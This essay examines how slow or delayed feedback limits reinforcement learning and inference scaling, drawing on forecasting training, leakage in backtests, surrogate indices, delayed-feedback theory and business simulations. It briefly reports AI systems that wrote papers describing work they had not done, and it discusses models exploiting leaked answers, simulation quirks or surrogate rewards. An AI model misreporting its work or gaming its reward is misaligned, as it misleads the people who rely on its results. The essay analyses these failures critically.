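Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. One test question was whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on 19 February. A forecast of 70% gets a reward of −0.09 if the launch happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, that forecast averages −0.21, while forecasts of 50% and 90% both average −0.25. The average reward is therefore highest when the forecast matches the true probability, and both exaggeration and excessive caution lower it.

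These scores contain no grading errors, but they are noisy. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores better than one of 60% by only 0.01 on average, and it scores worse by 0.13 whenever the event doesn't happen. Reliably telling the two forecasters apart takes around 660 such questions.

Noise of this kind also causes problems for GRPO, the method that compares each rollout with others on the same question. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and a group contains two rollouts, one forecasting 90% and the other 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores 0.01 higher. If it doesn't, the 100% forecast scores 0.19 lower, which more than cancels its frequent small gains. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so in a group of two the higher score always becomes +1 and the lower −1, whatever the gap. The 100% forecast then has an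 average advantage of +0.8, and training pushes the model towards certainty. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with ordinary GRPO, compared with 7.9% without the division.

Their best model used ReMax, a related method that also avoids the division. It had 14 billion parameters and trained on the 10,000 Polymarket questions plus 100,000 that a language model had written from news articles and other sources. The researchers combined seven of its answers to each of 1,265 test questions:

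| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. With perfect calibration, events given a 70% forecast happen 70% of the time. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap in Brier score between the original model and the market. The lead over o1 is less certain, because combining answers helps by itself. A second version, trained with the modified GRPO, scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 was not statistically significant. In a simulation of one-share bets, the ReMax model made \$52 on \$433, but the untrained model also made a profit, so the trading result is weaker evidence that training helped.

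The model trained on each question only once, in chronological order. When it saw questions again after learning their outcomes, it memorised the answers. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe for developers, makes two passes over 1,024 questions, but most of the improvement comes in the first pass.

Running eight processors for three days cost about \$1,150, at \$2 per processor-hour. Forecasting questions also cost little to produce, because a model can write them from old news. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on such questions forecast as well as OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

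Independent outcomes are harder to add than questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster could answer them all as if one candidate were certain to win and have an even chance of an excellent score. The same dependence limits training, because even if a model writes 500 more questions about the consequences of that election, they still depend on a single election result.

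### How later information leaks in

Training a model to forecast past events works only if it doesn't already know what happened, and filtering headlines by date doesn't ensure this. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to dates before December 2018, a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, probably because the search engine ranked old pages using newer knowledge. Some pages also carry the wrong date. One dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October.

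The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a developer uses the question in 2025 because it has been settled. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only a "no" could have been settled by then. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be deduced from timing in this way. Questions written from old news can have the same problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

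The third source is the model's own training data. Developers publish a cutoff date for this data, but these dates are approximate. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, because in October the press was already discussing a visit.

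A few leaks can distort a result considerably. Suppose a model's Brier score would be 0.20 without leaks, but later information lets it answer a tenth of the questions almost perfectly. Its measured score improves to 0.18. That false gain is larger than the difference between o1 and the model Turtel and colleagues trained. To limit leaks in their test set, they used only forecast dates after the last training question had resolved, and only questions that had been due to close before they assembled the data. They also used OpenAI's o3 model to find and remove questions whose headlines gave away later events.

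Measuring the remaining leakage is difficult because fresher background knowledge can also legitimately improve a model's forecasts of recent events. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) therefore separates this recency effect from leakage, which it defines as the average amount by which a test on past events understates the model's true error. Sometimes it is enough to put an upper limit on the effect of leakage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) found the current market price, or a figure close to it, in 8 of the 1,024 news summaries it gave to models. Four of these were among the 512 summaries used in its main comparison. A model could lose at most 5 points on any question, so the leaks could change the average gap between two models by at most 5 × 4/512, or 0.039. This is much smaller than the 0.2 to 0.3 by which the trained models led Claude 3.5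 Sonnet.

Leaks of information from after the cutoff date do more harm in training than in testing, because the model gets a high reward for exploiting them and learns to look for giveaways instead of weighing evidence. *TEMPO* (2026) adds a penalty for leaks to the reward. The model has to date each piece of evidence it cites, and it is penalized for any from after the cutoff. Rewards for accuracy count fully only when no rollout in the group leaks. If each rollout has a 10% chance of leaking, a group of eight is clean only 43% of the time, so the model has to stop leaking before it can consistently get the full reward for accuracy. The check covers only the evidence the model cites, so later knowledge could still influence the probability it states.

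### Waiting for the answer

An outcome can't leak into a forecast made before the event happens. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on such forecasts. Every evening at 20:00, their system gathered about 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas would reach a certain temperature. The model searched the web and made four forecasts per question, and the system stored the rollouts. At 20:30 the next day, the system looked up the outcomes, filled in the rewards and updated the model.

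On this schedule, the model answers each new batch half an hour before it learns from the previous one, so every update uses rollouts from a slightly older version. The models still became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days, and they also improved on questions in other formats, such as predicting the price of pigs. If questions took a month to resolve, daily training could continue after the first month, but the rollouts would be about 30 versions old.

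The larger loss came from missing answers. On average, the system could not retrieve the outcomes of 35.65% of questions in time and discarded them, which wasted about 700 of each day's 2,000 rollouts. Discarding them may also have skewed the training, because postponed events are more likely to drop out than events that run to schedule. The models could also look up betting odds, so they may have partly learned to copy other people's forecasts.

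Although the questions came from 72 websites and covered a wide range of subjects, the system could grade most of them in a day without human labour. The wait depended on how far in the future the predicted events were, not on the range of subjects. But a model trained to forecast tomorrow's weather and football results may not get better at forecasting the next decade.

### Actions that nobody has tried

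Old records are much less useful for scoring decisions. If a model recommends a new treatment for a patient who died in 2019, the hospital's files show only what happened under the treatment the patient received. Any other patients who received the suggested treatment may have been younger or less ill. Somebody has to try the action, preferably on randomly chosen people, and wait for the outcome.

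An early outcome can sometimes stand in for a late one. Medical researchers call the early outcome a surrogate, for example when they measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine several surrogates using two datasets. One comes from an experiment and shows who received the treatment and what happened to them early on. The other doesn't record the treatment but follows people long enough to show both early and late outcomes. Researchers use the second dataset to predict the late outcome from the early ones, and each person's predicted late outcome is their surrogate index. The estimated effect of the treatment is the difference in the average index between treated and untreated people in the experiment.

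Suppose a city tries smaller classes and wants to know how many more pupils will finish school. In records from elsewhere, graduation rates are 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. If smaller classes raise the mathematics score by 5 points and the reading score by 2, the predicted gain in the graduation rate is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2, or 3.2 percentage points.

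This is valid only under strong assumptions. Within the experiment, treated and untreated people must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Surrogacy requires that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early ones. In symbols, the outcome Y must be independent of the treatment W once the surrogates S and the person's background X are known:

Y ⊥ W | S, X

Smaller classes would violate this assumption if they also taught children patience, which helps them graduate but doesn't show in test scores. Comparability requires early and late outcomes to be related in the same way in both datasets. One might doubt this in a World Bank blog post's example, where researchers test job training in Guatemala but use Mexican records to predict its long-term effect.

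### Eighteen months in place of nine years

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and the data cover both groups for 36 quarters (nine years). Over that time, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

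The researchers then set aside the late results from Riverside and tried to predict them. They took the link between early and late outcomes from 13,725 people in three other places, ignoring who had received help there. They compared the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the effect so far will last:

| Quarters observed | Surrogate index | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
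| 3 | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |
| 36 (true effect 6.4) | 5.8 points | 6.4 points |

After a year and a half, the index was close to the nine-year result, while the naive estimate was nearly twice as large. The programme pushed people to take any job quickly, and its effect was large at first and then faded. The index accounted for the fading because the other records showed how well early employment usually predicts later employment.

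Once the researchers restored the late data, they could also test the assumptions. Surrogacy clearly failed when the early outcomes covered only one quarter, but six quarters of outcomes accounted for almost all of the programme's effect. Comparability failed even with six quarters. Over the nine years, employment in Riverside was about 1.1 percentage points lower than among people elsewhere with the same background and early record, so an index built from the other places predicts too much employment there. If that error is the same for treated and untreated people, it cancels out in the comparison between them, which may be why the estimate was still good. Other violations wouldn't cancel out. Without the comparability assumption, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4 points.

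It took nine years of data to confirm that six quarters were enough to predict the long-term result. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that later programmes of the same kind can reuse them. Each kind of programme would then need the long wait only once, provided that new programmes work in roughly the same way as old ones.

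Technology companies have more chances to check a surrogate index against real outcomes. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared decisions based on an index with decisions based on two months of real data at Netflix. Of the changes that the index favoured, 79% also passed at two months, and the index found 65% of all the changes that passed. To make up for the changes the index missed, Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests, each lasting two weeks. Many companies use a simpler method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes this "autosurrogate" as the short-term effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. The right factor for Riverside at six quarters would have been 0.55, but nobody could have known that in advance.

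Training a decision rule is a harder test of the index than estimating one effect. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for deciding which customers to target, with the goal of increasing revenue over 18 months. A rule trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice, but training on the index was much more useful. The index-trained rule chose among actions that the company had already tried on its customers. A model that can invent new actions could find ones that raise the index without improving the long-term outcome. For example, a model rewarded on the six-quarter employment index might steer people into temporary jobs that end after eighteen months.

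### A surrogate that failed

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats, which doctors regarded as a warning sign of sudden death. Drugs could suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. It first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to the drug or a placebo.

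NEJM Journal Watch gives the final death counts for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers had stopped this part of the trial in 1989. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, patients on the drugs died of heart rhythm disturbances even though the drugs suppressed the extra beats.

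If a model had learned to prescribe with suppression of extra beats as its reward, it would have received nearly the maximum reward for prescribing either drug. The count of extra beats was accurate, but it was a poor surrogate for survival because the drugs also affected survival in a way the count didn't capture. A surrogate index built from the records of untreated patients would probably have had the same flaw, since those records contain no information about the drugs' effects.

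Surrogate outcomes can also mislead outside medicine. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how one change to a digital service can raise short-term engagement but lower long-term retention. Engagement predicts retention in old data because enthusiastic users both spend more time on a service and stay longer. Constant notifications may increase the time people spend without making them more enthusiastic, and may eventually drive them away.

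CAST needed 1,498 patients for an average of ten months, or about 1,250 patient-years, to measure the true outcome of these drugs against a placebo. The trial covered only one kind of patient, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors wrongly extended its result to people with other heart conditions. A reward based on real survival would also cover only the patients studied, and a model trained on it could wrongly apply the result to others.

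A developer who has to use a surrogate can reduce the risk by still collecting the late outcome for some cases and correcting the predictor as results arrive, as in active measurement. These corrections arrive late, and how much the delay matters depends on how many decisions the model makes in the meantime.

### What a delay costs in theory

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyses mathematically how much delay increases a learner's regret, which is the total reward of the best fixed choice in hindsight minus the reward the learner earned. The learner makes n decisions in a row and observes the result of each only after τ more decisions.

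How much delay harms a learner depends on whether the odds of each outcome stay the same. In a stochastic problem they do, even though individual results vary at random, so an old result is as informative as a new one. The learner loses something while it waits for the missing results, but the loss doesn't grow with every further decision. It depends on the largest number of results outstanding at any time, which is τ when every result arrives τ decisions late.

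In an adversarial problem, the rewards can change in any way, including the worst possible one. Joulani and colleagues handle this by running several copies of an ordinary learning method. A copy that has made a decision waits for its result before making another, and the other copies decide in the meantime. With a delay of τ, this takes τ + 1 copies, and each makes only a small share of the decisions. If the ordinary method has a regret of at most f(n), the total is at most

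(τ + 1) · f(n / (τ + 1))

For many methods f(n) grows with the square root of n, and the delay then multiplies the regret by √(τ + 1). Ignoring constants, a delay of 99 decisions has these effects:

| Decisions | No delay | Delay, stable odds | Delay, changing rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | about 200 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 1,100 | 10,000 |

The delay doubles the loss over 10,000 decisions when the odds are stable, but hardly matters over a million. When rewards change, the loss stays ten times as large as it would be without the delay. No method can avoid this in the worst case when the learner sees how every option would have done. For example, if the best choice changes every 100 decisions, the learner finds out what worked in one period only when the next has begun. Joulani and colleagues don't know whether the same limit holds when the learner sees only the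 result of its own choice, as is usual with treatments and policies.

A hospital is closer to the first case because drug effects are fairly stable. If it treats ten patients a day and waits a year for each result, about 3,650 results are outstanding at any time. That is a serious but fixed loss for those patients. Prices and marketing are closer to the second case. Competitors respond and tastes change, so a two-year-old result may describe a market that no longer exists.

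The theory measures time in decisions rather than years. A government that reforms its pensions once a decade never has many results outstanding, but it would need centuries to make even a few dozen decisions. The analysis also doesn't transfer directly to language models. Running 100 copies would mean training 100 separate models, each on a hundredth of the data, while training a single model on old rollouts runs into the mismatch that led Cursor to collect fresh reactions. Later theory addresses long episodes instead. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that in some problems, learning from a single score at the end takes exponentially more attempts than learning from a score at each step, even if the single score arrives immediately.

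### Simulated businesses

A simulation can compress a year of business into the time a model needs to make its decisions. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The individual tasks are simple, but the models' performance often deteriorated over long runs. A second version covers a simulated year, and another has several models compete, each with its own machine. *AutoVend* (2026) lists similar simulations of a supermarket, single online shops and a group of shops that share a warehouse.

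Most of these benchmarks score a model mainly by how much money it has made. As *AutoVend* notes, a final balance gives little information about why a model succeeded or failed, so newer benchmarks also trace gains and losses to particular actions. Such partial scores need care when used as training rewards, since rewarding good daily restocking in the 90-day shop simulation reduced the final profit.

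The final balance is a surrogate for profit in a real shop, and it depends on something like comparability, meaning that an action must have roughly the same consequences in the simulation as in reality. The simulation's designers have to decide how customers respond to higher prices, and a model in training can exploit any mistake. If simulated demand never falls after a week of empty shelves, the reward won't reflect the customers a real shop might permanently lose. Measuring that loss takes months of real sales data.

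Success in a simulation shows that a model can keep track of stock and cash over hundreds of decisions, which a real shop also requires. It doesn't show that the model can deal with a supplier who lies or a customer who wants a refund, unless the simulation includes them realistically. A direct test would put several models in charge of real vending machines for a few months and check whether those with the highest simulated balances also earn the most. The test would have to be repeated as the models improve, because longer training in the simulation gives a model more opportunity to learn the simulation's quirks.

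## What slow feedback means for scaling inference-time computation

A trained model can give better answers if it uses more inference-time computation, which is the computation it does while working on a problem. It can write out more reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and submit the best one. Neither method changes the model's weights, so neither needs a reward signal. This looks like a way around slow rewards. If it takes years to find out whether a treatment worked, a developer could train the model on mathematics and then give it a week to think about the treatment.

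The argument that this will disappoint has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Longer reasoning improves answers only if training has taught the model to use it.
2. That training needs many scored rollouts.
3. Some domains supply scores slowly.
4. In those domains, the gains from longer reasoning should therefore come slowly.

Laboratories and medical trials leave little doubt about the third premise. The first two hold better for some models and tasks than for others. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a model can't learn to reason at length on tasks that are scored quickly and then use that skill on tasks that are scored slowly.

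### What training adds to longer reasoning

In early 2025, Epoch AI noted that models such as the original GPT-4 improved little when told to think for longer. Better prompts helped somewhat, but the benefit shrank quickly as the reasoning got longer. But with reinforcement learning, R1-Zero learned to write long chains of reasoning because these led to right answers more often.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord estimates how much of the benefit depends on length. He compares two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from the earlier one. At the same number of tokens, the reasoning model scored only a little higher. Most of its improvement came from being able to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Training had mainly taught the model to use more computation, which supports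 the first premise.

Extra time does little for a model that can't organise the work. Inc. Russia reports a test in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and about 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, mostly because the systems described work they hadn't done. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours per problem and GLM-5.3 averaged 13.9, and both did poorly. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a median time of 1.3 hours. Because these are different models, the figures don't show what ten more hours would have done for any one of them. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which may have helped its ranking.

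Whether the second premise holds depends on how much the model still has to learn. R1-Zero needed 5.3 million rollouts, but models that already succeeded fairly often improved with fewer. Software repair improved after 24,000 rollouts, and Physical Intelligence's robots improved at each task after about 2,000 or fewer. A developer who wants to teach a model long reasoning about, say, crop breeding may need far fewer rollouts if the model can already reason at length about something else.

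### How many updates fit into a year

R1-Zero's training took about 650 rounds. How long the same number of rounds would take elsewhere depends on the length of one cycle:

| Length of one cycle | Updates per year | Time for 650 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours, as with Cursor's Composer | about 1,750 | 4.5 months |
| 20 days, as in Ginkgo's last rounds | about 18 | 36 years |
| 1 year | 1 | 650 years |

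The table overstates the disadvantage of slow domains, because developers can collect more results in each round and may need fewer rounds. Ginkgo's laboratory tested thousands of mixtures at a time, and the robots improved after two rounds.

A developer can also start new rollouts before the old scores arrive. If each score takes 20 days and a new batch starts every day, scores arrive daily from the twentieth day on, which allows about 345 updates in the first year. But each update uses rollouts from a model about 20 versions old, and the year still has time for only 18 successive rounds in which each round's rollouts come from a model trained on the previous round's scores.

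In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers whether training can work under these conditions. He describes rollouts at the time as having 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The tasks people hope to train on next, such as scientific and robotic work, would need one million to 100 million tokens, and feedback could take hours or days.

For this to work, he argues, training methods would have to assign credit across millions of tokens and stay stable when training on outdated rollouts. He sees some reasons for optimism. The machines that generate rollouts and those that update the weights don't have to communicate constantly, so developers can spread the work over several data centres. Researchers also once expected mathematics to need graders for each step of reasoning, but simpler methods worked better.

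Lambert counters that hard problems usually require many interactions, and that the harder a problem is, the less often a model can try it repeatedly or in parallel. He is slightly pessimistic because such training would resemble complex robotics research, where reinforcement learning on whole tasks isn't the leading method. The robots that learned to make espresso from one verdict per attempt are a partial counterexample, although they started from many human demonstrations.

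OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, can produce millions of tokens per request. OpenAI says it trained the model on tasks that use browsing and programming tools. Lambert infers that training makes the model more reliable at individual steps, and that OpenAI gets it to do long tasks by prompting it and letting it run. If so, a model could learn from fast scores to search the literature, analyse data and write code, and then combine these skills on a problem whose outcome takes years to appear. But it would have had little practice at deciding which experiments are worth a long wait.

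### How much training is longer reasoning worth?

Ord's paper also compares the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from longer reasoning. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's score on AIME, the mathematics competition. One showed how the score rose with the computation used in reinforcement learning, and the other with the computation used per problem. Both covered roughly a hundredfold increase in computation.

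A hundred times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in training therefore adds about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more training. In general, multiplying training by some factor gives the same gain as multiplying inference by the square root of that factor.

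The 10,000 figure is approximate. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points would take an increase of about 4,300-fold. A later OpenAI graph, which covers o1 and its successor o3, shows the score rising from 26% to 88% as the training grew 10,000-fold, which implies about 7,400-fold for the same 60 points. Ord also found that o3, with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, which fits his rule.

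Poor returns mattered little at first because reinforcement learning used so little computation. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase between o1 and o3 would have raised total training computation from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pre-training, or by 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pre-training, which xAI suggested was true of its Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

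Ord expected developers to get perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability by scaling reinforcement learning 10 or 100 times beyond GPT-5. He thought they would then have to rely mostly on longer reasoning, which costs money at every use. A month earlier, he had allowed for only one more tenfold increase in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the first version of the paper. In 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI forecast that computation for reasoning training might catch up with total training computation within about a year and then grow about fourfold annually, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. By Ord's rule, a year of fourfold growth would be worth only a doubling of inference.

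If each round is the same size, a developer with 18 rounds per year gets about a hundredth of the training that one with 1,750 gets. Under Ord's rule, making up for the missing training would take ten times as much inference, because the square root of 100 is 10. Ord derived the rule from models that had already learned to use long reasoning. In a domain where the model hasn't learned this, ten times as many tokens might help very little. Ord also knew of no OpenAI training curves for anything except AIME, where scores are immediate.

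Paying for inference at every use may matter less in slow domains. Raising the cost from \$1 to \$100 per request would make a programming assistant that answers millions of requests unaffordable, but it would be trivial for a laboratory that asks the model to plan one experiment every 20 days.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that when a model can solve a task by working longer, this often seems more efficient than further reinforcement learning. It also agrees that the harder tasks that reinforcement learning makes possible tend to need long, expensive outputs. But it doubts that these outputs will stay expensive, and it doubts the figure of 10,000.

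Epoch AI compares the cost of two models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold per year. Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at 5 to 10 times per year. At the faster rate, a task that costs \$50,000 today would cost \$500 in two years. In a September 2026 Epoch AI article, Roodman and Bye put the fall in AI's price at 13 times per year.

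Ord's estimate of 10,000 depends on a few points on graphs from which OpenAI had removed most of the numbers. Training methods have also probably improved since o1 and o3. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which a newer method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in computation, though on a far smaller scale. If the training line became twice as steep, it would be as steep as the inference line, and the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100.

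Falling token prices help less when the developer is waiting for results, because cheaper tokens don't make a protein form faster. Some of the savings also come from training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, which requires a large model that can already do the task. Epoch AI notes that these small models tend to be more brittle than you would expect from their benchmark scores. Its second objection, that the data are thin, applies even more to slow domains, where a training curve with many points would take years to collect.

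### Choosing among attempts without a grader

Slow feedback is also a problem after training, when the model is in use, because a model that makes many attempts needs some way to choose among them.

Helen Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that scaling inference-time computation works so well when a program can grade the answers because the model can try again until one passes. In OpenAI's best-known demonstration, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI and scored 88%, though OpenAI didn't disclose how it chose the answer to submit.

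Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and makes 50 independent attempts. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. A perfect grader would find a right attempt whenever there was one, so the user would get a right answer 92% of the time. Without a grader, picking an attempt at random gives a right answer 5% of the time, the same as making only one attempt.

Most real graders make some mistakes. Let p be the model's pass rate, a the share of right answers that the grader accepts and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

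p · a / (p · a + (1 − p) · b)

This chance doesn't depend on the number of attempts. If the user picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all of them when the grader accepts none, the results are:

| Grader | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Accepts 90% of right and 10% of wrong answers | 25% | 32% | 32% |
| Accepts 90% of right and 1% of wrong answers | 36% | 78% | 83% |
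| Perfect | 40% | 92% | over 99% |

With the first imperfect grader, going from 50 attempts to 1,000 brings no improvement, because the wrong answers that pass increase along with the right ones. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% helps far more. A 10% error rate is realistic for a cheap judge such as GPT-4o mini. Judging whole research projects is probably harder. In the Carnegie Mellon test, scientists agreed with the AI judge about quality in only about two-thirds of cases.

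A vote among the attempts can sometimes replace a grader. If the right answer comes up 5% of the time and the rest are hundreds of different mistakes, the right answer will probably be the most common of 1,000 attempts. But if one mistake comes up 20% of the time, it will win, and more attempts make this more certain. Voting is also awkward for treatment plans and research reports, because no two are identical and somebody has to decide which ones count as the same answer.

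The 92% is also optimistic, because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half of the problems and no chance on the other half. The average pass rate is still 5%, but 50 attempts at each problem will produce a right answer for only about half of them. METR saw something like this with GPT-5 on tasks near the limit of its ability.

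Toner adds that a definite answer isn't always easy to check. For example, somebody has to run an experiment to find out whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical. A poem that must follow a list of unusual rules has no single right answer, but a reader can quickly see whether it follows them. A model can therefore use repeated attempts much more easily on the poem than on the reaction.

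Slow checks are still useful when many attempts can be tested at once. A laboratory can test 50 mixtures on one plate, so finding the best one takes no longer than testing a single mixture. But a doctor can't try 50 treatments on one patient, and a government can't run 50 pension systems to see which one people prefer in 30 years. For such decisions, the model has to choose before any result exists, so the quality of its choice depends on its own judgement or that of whoever checks it.

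### When thinking can replace waiting

Slow feedback also makes longer reasoning more valuable in one respect. Suppose a model designs experiments, the laboratory takes 480 hours (20 days) to return the results, and the model uses them to design the next round. It reaches its goal after six rounds if it thinks for 10 hours before each one. Suppose that with 100 hours of thought per round it would design better experiments and need only five. The table compares this with software work in which tests take six minutes:

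| Work | Rounds | Thinking per round | Waiting per round | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, short thinking | 6 | 10 hours | 480 hours | 2,940 hours |
| Laboratory, long thinking | 5 | 100 hours | 480 hours | 2,900 hours |
| Software, short thinking | 6 | 10 hours | 0.1 hours | 61 hours |
| Software, long thinking | 5 | 100 hours | 0.1 hours | 501 hours |

In the laboratory, thinking ten times as long is worthwhile if it saves even one round. In software, it makes the work eight times slower, and the model would do better to run the tests. The longer each result takes, the longer the model can think to save a round. If each result took a year, the model could think for about 1,760 hours, or ten weeks, before each of five rounds and still finish as soon as it would with six rounds and 10 hours of thinking before each.

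Speeding up the model's thinking saves almost no time. If the model needed one hour per round instead of ten, the six laboratory rounds would take 2,886 hours, less than 2% below the original total. Faster chips are therefore more useful for letting the model do more thinking than for finishing sooner. Copies of a model can also work in parallel. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic had its Fable 5.2 model coordinate more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to write an operating system. If a laboratory could divide the 100 hours of thought among ten copies without losing anything, five rounds would take 2,450 hours.

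Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent publications, reports a 4.6-fold increase in a year in capacity for running AI agents, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general. Laboratories, hospitals and schools are unlikely to shorten the wait for results nearly as fast, so it should become worthwhile to use more and more inference-time computation on each experiment.

The example's weak point is its assumption that more thought saves a round. This is plausible when the missing information already exists, for example in published papers or in old results that the model hasn't analysed thoroughly. In the protein project, access to the web and the best published recipe may have helped GPT-5 in this way. More thought is much less likely to help when the information doesn't exist yet. GPT-5 could hardly have worked out which mixtures would do well in test tubes but badly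 in small wells, because that depended on equipment details nobody had measured.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse if the model has learned to reason only about problems with clear answers. It may build a long, consistent explanation on an early mistake, and without new results nothing corrects the mistake. Training penalizes this habit thousands of times in domains with fast feedback, but where feedback is slow the model might have to rely on habits it learned elsewhere.

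### Does skill from auto-graded work spread?

The argument from delay depends on an unstated assumption that reasoning skill learned in mathematics and programming doesn't carry over to other fields. Whether it does is one of Toner's two big questions, along with how many more kinds of work developers will find ways to grade automatically. She sees some signs that it does. Even before reasoning models, researchers had found that training on more computer code improved performance on logical problems that involved no code. Reasoning models have also learned from mathematics and programming to notice mistakes, try again, and divide a problem into parts. These habits should be useful for planning an experiment or a course of treatment.

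Developers publish little about their training, so it is hard to find out how far skill learned from mathematics and programming spreads to other work. Deep Research does well at work outside both fields, but this is evidence that skill spreads only if o3 had learned so much from mathematics and code that a small number of browsing tasks sufficed. Toner couldn't tell whether that had happened or whether OpenAI had managed to grade browsing tasks automatically on a large scale.

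A controlled study would take two copies of a model, train one only on problems that a program can grade, and then have people compare the two on other work. DeepSeek's published figures come fairly close to this. DeepSeek-R1 started from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, and its additional training included much mathematics and contest programming but little reinforcement learning on software engineering. It improved far more in programming contests, where solutions could be scored quickly, than at real software repairs, where scoring was slower and the gain was modest. R1 also went through other stages of training, so even the modest gain may not be transfer from mathematics and contest programming.

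Newer models also have uneven strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, by field. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. Different models led the two fields even though programs can grade much of the work in both. Each company may have trained more on one field, but that would matter less if skill transferred easily between them.

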